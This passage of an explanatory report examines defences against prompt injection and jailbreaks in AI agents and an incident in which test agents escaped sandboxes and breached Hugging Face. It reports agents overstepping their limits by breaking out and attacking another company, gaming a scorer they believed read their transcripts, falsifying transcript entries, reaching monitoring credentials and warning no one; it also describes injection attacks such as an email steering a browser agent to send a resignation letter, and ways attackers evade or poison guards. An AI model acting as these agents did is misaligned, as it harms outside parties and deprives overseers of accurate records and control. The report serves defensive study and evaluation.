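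On ordinary prompts, the updated guard had a median F1 score of 85%, which hardly changed during the updates. If the score was calculated in the usual way for the unsafe class, a guard that blocked everything would get 80%, because 640 of the 954 prompts were unsafe. AdaptiveGuard also scored 80% when the researchers retrained all its weights instead of using LoRA. The paper does not give a separate false positive rate after the updates, which would show how many harmless prompts the guard had started to block.

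CAITLYN adds detection rules, which are short scripts written by a language model. The system accepts a script only if it matches every attack example it was given and flags no more than one of five harmless samples. With so few samples, a rule that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless text would pass the harmless-sample check about 92% of the time. A second filter removes rules that are too broad. The system made 77 attempts at writing rules for a new collection of attacks, 18 of which succeeded and produced 24 rules. Only four of those rules survived the second filter.

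With those four rules, the average attack success rate across three agents fell from about 78% to 39%. The collection contained 200 attacks from nine families, including the 100 that the researchers had set aside for writing rules. The results for one agent, OpenClaw, show a sharp division that is not visible in the average.

| Attack families | Attacks | Successful before | Successful after |
|---|---|---|---|
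| Three that the new rules covered well | 75 | 73 | 0 |
| Four that they barely affected | 85 | 81 | 77 |
| Two that never succeeded, even without a defence | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 200 | 154 | 77 |

In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues introduced the attack families one after another and tested the system on 100 attacks it had not used to write rules. Detection rose only from 16% to 30%. All 14 extra detections came from two small families. Ten were from a family that had never succeeded against any of the three agents, so the updates caught only four more attacks of a kind that threatened them.

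The new rules in that experiment left the false positive rate unchanged at 1.6%. The rest of the system blocked harmless input more often, and on one standard benchmark CAITLYN blocked between 13% and 19% of harmless tasks.

Self-Evolving Defense gives the agent written policies without changing its weights. Each policy sets out when it applies, what warning signs to look for and how to respond. The system groups related policies under more general ones. For each new request, it adds the three most relevant policies to the agent's instructions, along with the general policies above them.

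With the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash, this method cut the share of injections that succeeded on AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, from 49% to 0.42%. The agent completed the same share of harmless tasks as before (about 90%). In a test of risky code execution, the attack success rate fell from 95.6% to 11.3%.

The policies slightly reduced the agent's performance on other harmless work. On the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark about misuse of agents, the agent scored 66.9% without policies and 64.7% with 14 policies learned from harmful runs. Its refusal rate rose from zero to 5.1%. The score fell further, to 63.1%, when the system kept learning during the harmless tasks. The judge had wrongly marked some of those runs as harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar tasks. In one example, the agent had a legitimate reason to pay an investigator through a hidden website.

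Rules and policies have an advantage over weights because a person can read them. An engineer could see that a policy bans all payments through hidden websites and then narrow the ban. With AdaptiveGuard, the engineer would have to test the guard to find out what it had learned.

### When the attacker moves again

The attackers in the AdaptiveGuard experiments never changed their prompts in response to an update, so the results show how quickly a guard can learn a known attack but little about how well it works once attackers adapt.

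Liang and colleagues tested CAITLYN against an attacker that could adapt. They gave a language model the source code of the four new rules and 113 attacks that CAITLYN had blocked. The model had up to five tries at rewriting each attack, and after each try it learned whether the system had blocked it. In 50 cases, the attacker's goal required text that the rules always matched, so no valid rewrite could escape. Of the other 63 attacks, 38 got through, which is 60% of the 63 and 34% of all 113.

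The researchers then gave the 38 successful rewrites back to CAITLYN, which wrote one more rule that caught them all. They conclude that the system quickly closes such gaps, but they tested the new rule only on those same 38 attacks. CAITLYN rejects any rule that misses one of its examples, so it could not have accepted a rule that caught fewer. The experiment does not show whether the rule would stop new rewrites, and the attacker did not get another attempt after the rule was added.

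The repair also raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%, which means 20,000 false alarms per million harmless inputs instead of 4,000. Liang and colleagues call this a slight rise. If every round raised the rate by a similar amount, the system would become unusable after a few dozen rounds, though one repair is too little evidence to predict that.

Le and colleagues ran a longer contest using two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which revise their jailbreaks according to the agent's replies. The table compares the attackers' success rates against no defence, the best of four other defences, and Self-Evolving Defense.

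| Model and attacker | No defence | Best other defence | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

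The benefit was largest for DeepSeek, the easiest of the three models to jailbreak. In two of the six rows, the lead over the next-best defence was less than two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Part of the improvement comes from having a library of policies at all, so the researchers also tested how much continued updating adds. In a run of X-Teaming against GLM-5.2, the attacker succeeded 23.4% of the time without a defence, 13.4% when the system stopped learning after the first 100 harmful requests, and 9.4% when it kept learning throughout. Later updates helped, but the early ones accounted for 10 of the 14 percentage points of the total reduction.

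Updating also made successful attacks take more attempts. In a run of 100 harmful requests to DeepSeek, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 without a defence, in a median of three attempts. With the policies, it succeeded on 10, in a median of between 11 and 12 attempts. Some of those 10 successes came at the start, when the library was still empty.

This is the best evidence in the four studies that updates can withstand persistent attackers. However, the attackers saw only the agent's replies. They could not read the policies, whereas CAITLYN's attacker could read its rules, and they did not try to corrupt the learning process.

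### Forgetting old attacks

A neural network trained on new data can lose some of what it had learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In a guard, this could allow an old jailbreak to work again. To check, a tester has to run all the earlier attacks again after each update. If a(k, j) is the share of attack j that the guard catches after its kth update, the amount it has forgotten is

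$$\max_{i<k} a(i,j) - a(k,j)$$

Suppose a guard catches 98% of attempts using one attack after learning it, but only 70% after learning four more attacks. This forgetting, a drop of 28 percentage points, would not show up in a test on the newest attack alone.

Most of AdaptiveGuard's results cannot show whether the guard forgets earlier attacks, because the researchers reset it to its original version before each new attack. They also trained one guard on all ten attacks in turn. It caught 100% of each attack, or 98% on average if training stopped early. The paper concludes that the guard remembers older attacks, but it tested the guard on each attack only right after training on that attack, and did not retest the first attack after the tenth. The steady F1 score covers ordinary prompts, so it does not measure whether the guard remembers older attacks.

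Adding a rule does not change the existing ones, so CAITLYN should forget less. In the experiment with nine families, it still caught the attacks it had caught earlier. However, it allows at most 256 active rules and retires those that go unused. If an attacker returned to an old method after a long break, the rule against that method might be gone.

Le and colleagues started each benchmark with an empty library, so their main results do not show whether policies learned from one type of attack survive a long period of learning from other types. The system could keep an old policy and still fail to use it, because it selects only three policies for each request from a growing library.

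Developers can guard against all of these problems by saving all past attacks and rerunning them before each release. This would take much less work than finding new attacks.

### False reports and shared updates

Companies that use the same guard could share their updates, so that all of them gain protection when one is attacked. CAITLYN has an optional service for this. However, an attacker can pose as a victim and send a false report.

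Suppose a shop wants to disrupt its rivals' customer service agents, so it reports an ordinary sentence from their order confirmations as a prompt injection. If the service accepts the report, every subscriber's guard blocks messages containing that sentence. With 500 subscribers who each receive 100 such messages a day (again, illustrative numbers), one false report would block 50,000 harmless messages daily. Generated variants could extend the block to similar sentences.

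The report could even be true. The attacker could put the harmless sentence inside a real injection, as Nelson and colleagues' spammer put ordinary words into real spam. A reviewer would correctly label the message an attack, but the new rule might match the harmless sentence.

Testing on a few harmless samples would rarely catch this. If the sentence appears in 1% of harmless messages, a rule that blocks it would pass CAITLYN's five-sample check 99.9% of the time. A more useful test would use a large sample of each subscriber's own mail.

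Liang and colleagues recognise the risk. Sharing is off by default, and contributed rules take effect only after passing tests on the subscriber's system, an automated review and a check by human experts. These precautions are sensible, but the researchers did not test them against an attacker, and they describe a full poisoning campaign as an open research problem.

Human review also takes time, and on the earlier figures each day of delay allows 96 more successful attacks. One compromise is to let a new rule record what it would have blocked without blocking anything. CAITLYN does this for seven days or 50 scans when a rule was written without a concrete example of the attack. Fifty scans is a small sample, since a rule that wrongly flags 1% of harmless input would raise no false alarms about 60% of the time. Another option is to send an urgent rule to a few subscribers first and make it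 expire unless a reviewer approves it.

False reports can also waste the defender's capacity. CAITLYN writes new rules at most ten times a day by default, to keep attackers from running up its costs. An attacker might use up the day's allowance with fake attacks before launching a real one.

Attackers can also subscribe to the service and read every new rule. CAITLYN's own test showed how useful this is to an attacker. Secret rules would be harder to evade, but subscribers would have to block messages for reasons they could not check.

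## OpenAI's cycle of attack and repair for the Atlas browser agent

Developers who update a guard from observed jailbreaks can respond to an attack only after it has happened. To avoid this delay, OpenAI built an automated attacker for ChatGPT Atlas, the web browser it released in October 2025. The attacker searches for weaknesses in the browser's agent so that OpenAI can try to repair them before outsiders find them.

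### Why a browser agent is exposed

In agent mode, Atlas views web pages, clicks and types much as its user would, often while logged in to the user's accounts. An attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, not break into the browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any web page as places where such text could appear. An attacker who succeeds can use whatever access the agent has, perhaps to forward private email, send money or delete files.

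OpenAI illustrates this with an attack that its own system found. The attacker put an email in the user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

Outside researchers had also manipulated the agent soon after the launch, using a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Analysts at the research firm Gartner warned companies to ban AI browsers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*.

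### How the cycle works

OpenAI described its cycle in December 2025, after the automated attacker had found a new class of injections:

1. An attacker model proposes an injection. OpenAI trained this model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives a reward when it succeeds.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent on the injection and returns the agent's reasoning trace and actions.
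3. The attacker uses these to revise the injection and tries again, several times, before submitting a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the injections, giving priority to those that still work.
5. Engineers study the successful attacks for ways to improve monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards.
6. OpenAI releases the new agent, and the attacker starts on it.

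By the time OpenAI published this account, all Atlas users had the new agent. The company says its attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas earlier automated red teaming mostly found simple failures, such as a single unwanted action.

Step 4 is adversarial training, which Morphence also used for some of its image classifiers. Most of the attacks come from OpenAI's own model, so outsiders have much less chance to poison the training than with a spam filter that learns from incoming mail. They still have some influence, because OpenAI also imitates techniques it sees real attackers use.

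In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a later attacker of the same kind that trained alongside a varied group of defender models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red could alter one tool response or a few ordinary files, and automatic checks rejected attacks that broke these limits. The defenders earned rewards for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they could not score well by ignoring everything they read. OpenAI has used forerunners of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the accompanying post (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026).

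### The advantage of seeing the agent's reasoning

An outsider who tries an injection on Atlas can see what the agent does but not its reasoning trace, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. OpenAI's attacker can read the trace, which might show whether the agent recognised and dismissed a failed injection or never noticed it. Those two failures call for different changes to the attack. OpenAI argues that having the traces improves its chances of finding attacks before outsiders do.

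Wallace and colleagues provide some support for this. Their attacker succeeded more often when it received feedback after each attempt than when it made the same number of independent attempts. (In Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini probes, feedback made no difference, so the benefit probably depends on how well the attacker uses it.) But the feedback in OpenAI's system combines the reasoning trace with the agent's actions, the probabilities of its tokens and comments from other models. A tester would have to run the same attacker with and without the traces to find out what they contribute.

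Attackers can also succeed with less information. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and could watch the tool calls of a simulated copy. It then achieved all three of its goals on the live machine: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering an item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. An outsider could practise similarly by installing Atlas and watching how it handles pages they have written.

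OpenAI's argument therefore assumes that outsiders' poorer information and smaller computing budgets matter more than their numbers. Many outsiders can look for a weakness at once, using AI to help, and only one has to find it. In one of Wallace and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could query the target first.

If the traces help attackers, OpenAI has to keep them secret. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attacks that imitate the target's reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026. Outsiders with real traces would presumably find such imitations easier to write. The traces are also useful only as far as they reflect what the agent is doing, and OpenAI reports that traces from its newest model, GPT-6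 Astra, are harder to monitor than Sol's.

### Attacks found inside and outside the company

OpenAI says its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in reports from outsiders. This is good evidence that the attacker is inventive, but not that it also finds the attacks outsiders use, which are the ones most likely to reach users.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that, in the company's experience, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the plausible stories that fraudsters tell people. Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025, an email to a ChatGPT user that read like routine office business. It worked in half of the tests, and whoever wrote it had presumably never seen ChatGPT's private reasoning.

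OpenAI has compared GPT-Red directly with human attackers, using scenarios from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red is clearly the stronger attacker, but in principle the humans' successes could all have been among the 16% of scenarios where it failed. That is unlikely, and OpenAI could rule it out by publishing how many scenarios both succeeded in.

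A more useful test would train an agent on the internal attacker's injections and then measure how well it resists attacks from other sources. The December post includes no such test, no attack success rates for Atlas before or after the update, and no figure for how long a cycle takes.

### Google's measurements before and after training

Seven months earlier, Google DeepMind had published a before-and-after comparison in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no defence against injections, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had undergone adversarial training. In each test, the user asked for a summary of an email or a calendar event, and an injection in that text was meant to make Gemini send the user's passport number to the attacker.

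Shi and colleagues made the training data by generating thousands of successful injections and pairing each with a reply in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether the training also worked for a tool it had not covered. The table gives the success rates of three automated attack methods, each of which developed its injections against the model being tested.

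| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47% in attack success rates, a figure that is in percentage points and covers six comparisons. Beam Search, which builds injections from random-looking tokens, accounts for about 60% of the reduction. The other two methods produce ordinary language, and their success rates fell by an average of 29 points. A real attacker would choose the best method, TAP, which still succeeded more than half the time with email and almost always with the calendar. It also needed fewer queries than before (2,160 in both cases, down from 2,700 and 4,320).

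Shi and colleagues also tried a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing injections designed for Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers say that without adaptive attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

Their attackers saw the model's final output, and in some cases its output probabilities, but under the threat model they had no access to its reasoning. So attackers did not need reasoning traces to succeed, at least against Gemini 2.5. A highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 cost under $10.

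The comparison may understate what the training achieved, because Gemini 2.5 is more capable too, and Shi and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. The tests also left out the extra safeguards around the public version of Gemini. The researchers saw no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks after the training.

The researchers added a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, and this simple instruction helped far more than the training did. The table shows TAP's success rate in the calendar test.

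| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The warning has a practical drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, for example to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning suits their simple test, in which the attacker wants one unauthorised action, and would do worse against more complicated attacks. They consider adversarial training necessary but not sufficient.

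### OpenAI's later figures

OpenAI published more numbers in 2026, but for its models in general rather than for Atlas. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user types the attack. A browser agent mainly has to withstand indirect injections. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect injections succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often as direct ones.

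OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement on the company's own test and on 1,810 attacks from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan.

| Test of indirect injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, success per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |

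The two rows use different measures. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a 3.5-fold reduction. With or without this conversion, Astra improved much more on the test built around OpenAI's own attacker than on attacks collected elsewhere. This would be expected if adversarial training partly teaches a model to resist the kinds of attack that one attacker tends to use. The scenarios also differed, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, so training may not explain the whole gap.

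Even a threefold reduction on outside attacks is a substantial gain, and it is the best public evidence that OpenAI's approach works beyond its own tests. But Gray Swan's attacks date from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 suggests that adaptive attackers would succeed more often. The test was also not fully independent, because OpenAI ran it in collaboration with Gray Swan. For jailbreaks, OpenAI generated half of its fixed test prompts with an attacker kept out of training. Doing the same for injections would make those results more convincing.

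### Limiting what the agent may do

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that training can solve the problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), NCSC technical director David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the commands so that the database never treats it as one.

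A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritise some parts, but that only makes it less likely to follow instructions in the wrong part. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends using ordinary software to limit what a system can do, since those limits hold even when an attack on the model succeeds.

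OpenAI also says prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Critics think this effort is misdirected. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that red teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem, and that agents need much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow.

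David C quotes a strict rule from a discussion on social media that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Under this rule, an agent that had opened a stranger's email could not have sent a letter to the chief executive. It also could not read a supplier's invoice and pay it, which is the sort of job people want an agent to do. The Record reports that the idea's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

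OpenAI sets some limits on the Atlas agent. Users can run it in a logged-out mode, without access to their accounts. A system called Safe Url checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation and, if so, blocks the transfer or asks the user, even when the agent has not recognised the injection. But it would probably not have stopped the resignation letter, which caused harm without revealing any secret.

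A request for confirmation could have stopped the resignation. OpenAI says it designed its agents to ask before consequential actions such as sending an email, but it does not explain in the December post why this failed. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the confirmation policy was a set of written instructions, so the agent itself had to recognise when to ask. The tests used workplace tasks with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions.

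| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful or unauthorised outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a big difference to Sol and a small one to Astra, which made fewer mistakes to begin with. But the tests mostly measured the agent's own judgement, and an injection that causes an agent to make a payment might also cause it to skip asking for confirmation. Software that holds every payment until the user approves it would not have this weakness, although users who see many such requests may approve them unread.

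Limiting an agent's access interferes with some jobs more than others. An agent that summarises news pages can run logged out, which leaves an attacker little to steal through an injection. An agent that pays bills needs access to a bank account. If 100,000 bill-paying agents read an injection that worked at the average rate OpenAI measured for Astra in its own test, about 210 of them would obey it. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

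## Logs and reasoning traces in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

An agent with too much access can do damage even when nobody has hijacked it. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Both companies had records of the agents' activity, but OpenAI took more than a week to realise its agents were responsible.

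In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must turn the weakness into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. It also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to take over parts of those systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

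### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble well before the breach.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The behaviour continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
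| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the package service had failed | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the service |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the test that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasises OpenAI's response.

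The alert of 27 June supports that view. The monitoring tool worked, and responders correctly found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. That advice may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does now, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, and an alert about hacking is not very useful unless it also shows that the target is off limits.

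On 5 July, responders took the package service offline and fixed the flaws they had found. But the incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance, so OpenAI changed the system without fully explaining what had gone wrong. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw, and they soon set up a new message board. OpenAI says it trained these agents while the old board and internet route were available. Rebuilding the service deleted the old messages but could not undo anything the model had learned from using them.

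The alert of 19 July came more than eight days after agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems. It concerned a later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, which played no part in the Hugging Face breach. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already cancelled two of the credentials. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

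### What Hugging Face recorded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted anomaly detection first revealed the attack. The company shut the agents out on 13 July. It has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Much of the attack took place on a Saturday and Sunday, so weekend cover may have been weak.

Detection was probably not the only reason the attack ended. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time early on 12 July. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why, but an unrelated process may have shut them down. The attack was therefore much weaker by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

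Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the company's timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the evidence came from logs on a sandbox that the agents had used. Elastic, a security software company, reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the material with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked it, so the company had to use its own AI agents. Safeguards that prevent models from examining malicious code can therefore hinder the investigation of an attack.

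These logs recorded the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions.

### What the reasoning traces added

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' reasoning traces. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board.

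The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. To check for gaps in their transcripts, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the period.

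The traces also suggested a different motive. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended. Agents given these tasks soon worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving them. But their traces show that they assumed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

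An AI model classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new recruits. The reasons included learning about the scorer or gaining access to it in 97 cases, and finding solutions or records of other attempts in 89. The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The two motives often overlapped, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions, so it is probable but not certain that the scorer was the main motive.

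The agents were also wrong about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up any transcript checks, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. An investigator with only network logs would have struggled to explain why agents with valid answers had broken into another company.

None of the agents warned a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some gave reasons in their traces for not warning anyone, for example that reporting was not part of the task or that there was nobody to tell.

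### Agents that altered their transcripts

Because the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, many tried to falsify them. Agents showed clear interest in doing so in at least 20% of the transcripts, and about 7% contained false entries. In the most advanced cases, the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. Every false entry that Wijk and colleagues found was a small test, but they acknowledge that a more successful forgery would have been harder to detect.

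OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Yet the outside researchers found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the monitors use a different record from those transcripts, but OpenAI does not say in its report whether they do.

On 19 July, agents also obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The report does not say that the agents used these credentials. Monitoring that an agent can reach may become another target, so Bengio and colleagues recommend keeping it independent of the agent.

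Most of the transcripts in the inquiry were many millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description. The researchers found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

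### Is a reasoning trace an explanation?

The reasons a model gives in a trace may not be what caused its behaviour. The traces in this incident were unusually frank. One agent recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope of its task, but continued and gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". OpenAI also found that its models were very explicit about trying to deceive the scorer.

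Other evidence supports part of the account in the traces. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. One would expect this if impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and the comparison does not depend on whether the agents' traces were truthful.

The traces are weaker evidence about why the model was willing to behave like this. Many agents wrote about helping their peers, even when this put their own tasks at risk. OpenAI believes this habit developed because its models had learned that working with other agents was useful while training with a collaboration tool. An agent cannot observe its own training, so this cause is unlikely to appear in its trace. OpenAI found evidence for it by comparing traces from different stages of training. The more serious kinds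 of unauthorised communication became much more common as training progressed.

METR's researchers did not investigate the training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Experiments would also help, such as giving the same model only solvable tasks to see whether it still looks for a way out of the sandbox.

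The frankness of the traces may also depend on how developers treat them. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents tried to falsify their actions but not their reasoning. They suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. If a developer penalised models for incriminating traces, the models might learn to leave out the incriminating parts and still behave badly. OpenAI treats monitoring as one of several layers of defence, and having several layers matters more now that GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor.

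### Records that came too late

Most of the records that explained the attack did little to stop it.

| Record | Use before or during the attack | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security alerts | Revealed earlier break-ins, but not the attack on Hugging Face | Led staff to the agents' stored files |
| Messages between agents | Some staff had seen them, but senior responders did not know their importance | Showed how the agents shared out the work |
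| Agents' reasoning traces | OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of traces on internal coding | Revealed the probable motive |
| Hugging Face's security data | Raised the alarm | Helped to confirm the link with OpenAI |
| Logs on the sandbox the agents used | None reported | Let Hugging Face reconstruct about 17,600 actions |

Records make a later inquiry possible, but they speed up detection only if a person or program reads them in time and somebody has the authority to act. OpenAI's main change was to start reading research agents' traces while the agents are running.

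### Pauses, isolation and 30-minute alerts

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, cut the research sandboxes off from outside networks and removed their access to the package service. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still running. A company cannot pause a model reliably unless it knows everywhere the model is in use. OpenAI is building tools to find tests by type of work, agent or task and stop them.

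It is also putting two separate layers of network controls around risky agents, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding group of machines, so that a single flaw should no longer let an agent out.

The new monitoring works in stages:

1. A monitor examines agents' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get round security.
2. When it finds something worrying, it should notify staff within 30 minutes.
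3. The most serious alerts go to on-call staff at any hour.
4. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

The fourth step, the new rule that makes pausing the default, would have mattered most on 27 June. Staff investigated that alert and knew it was genuine, so a faster notification would not have changed their decision.

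A faster response would have mattered more on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the test until 17:37. By 14:43, the agents were reading the first of 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, and by 15:59 they had taken control of the underlying machine. If the new limits had applied to that alert, staff would have paused the test by 13:03, even if they had used the full hour.

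### Evidence that the new monitoring works

OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A pause an hour after the alert would probably have prevented the breach. But OpenAI made this assessment afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Nobody outside the company has confirmed it, since Wijk and colleagues' inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs.

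The agents also had no reason to hide their reasoning from this monitor, because it was not yet watching them. An agent that expected someone to read its trace might write less in it.

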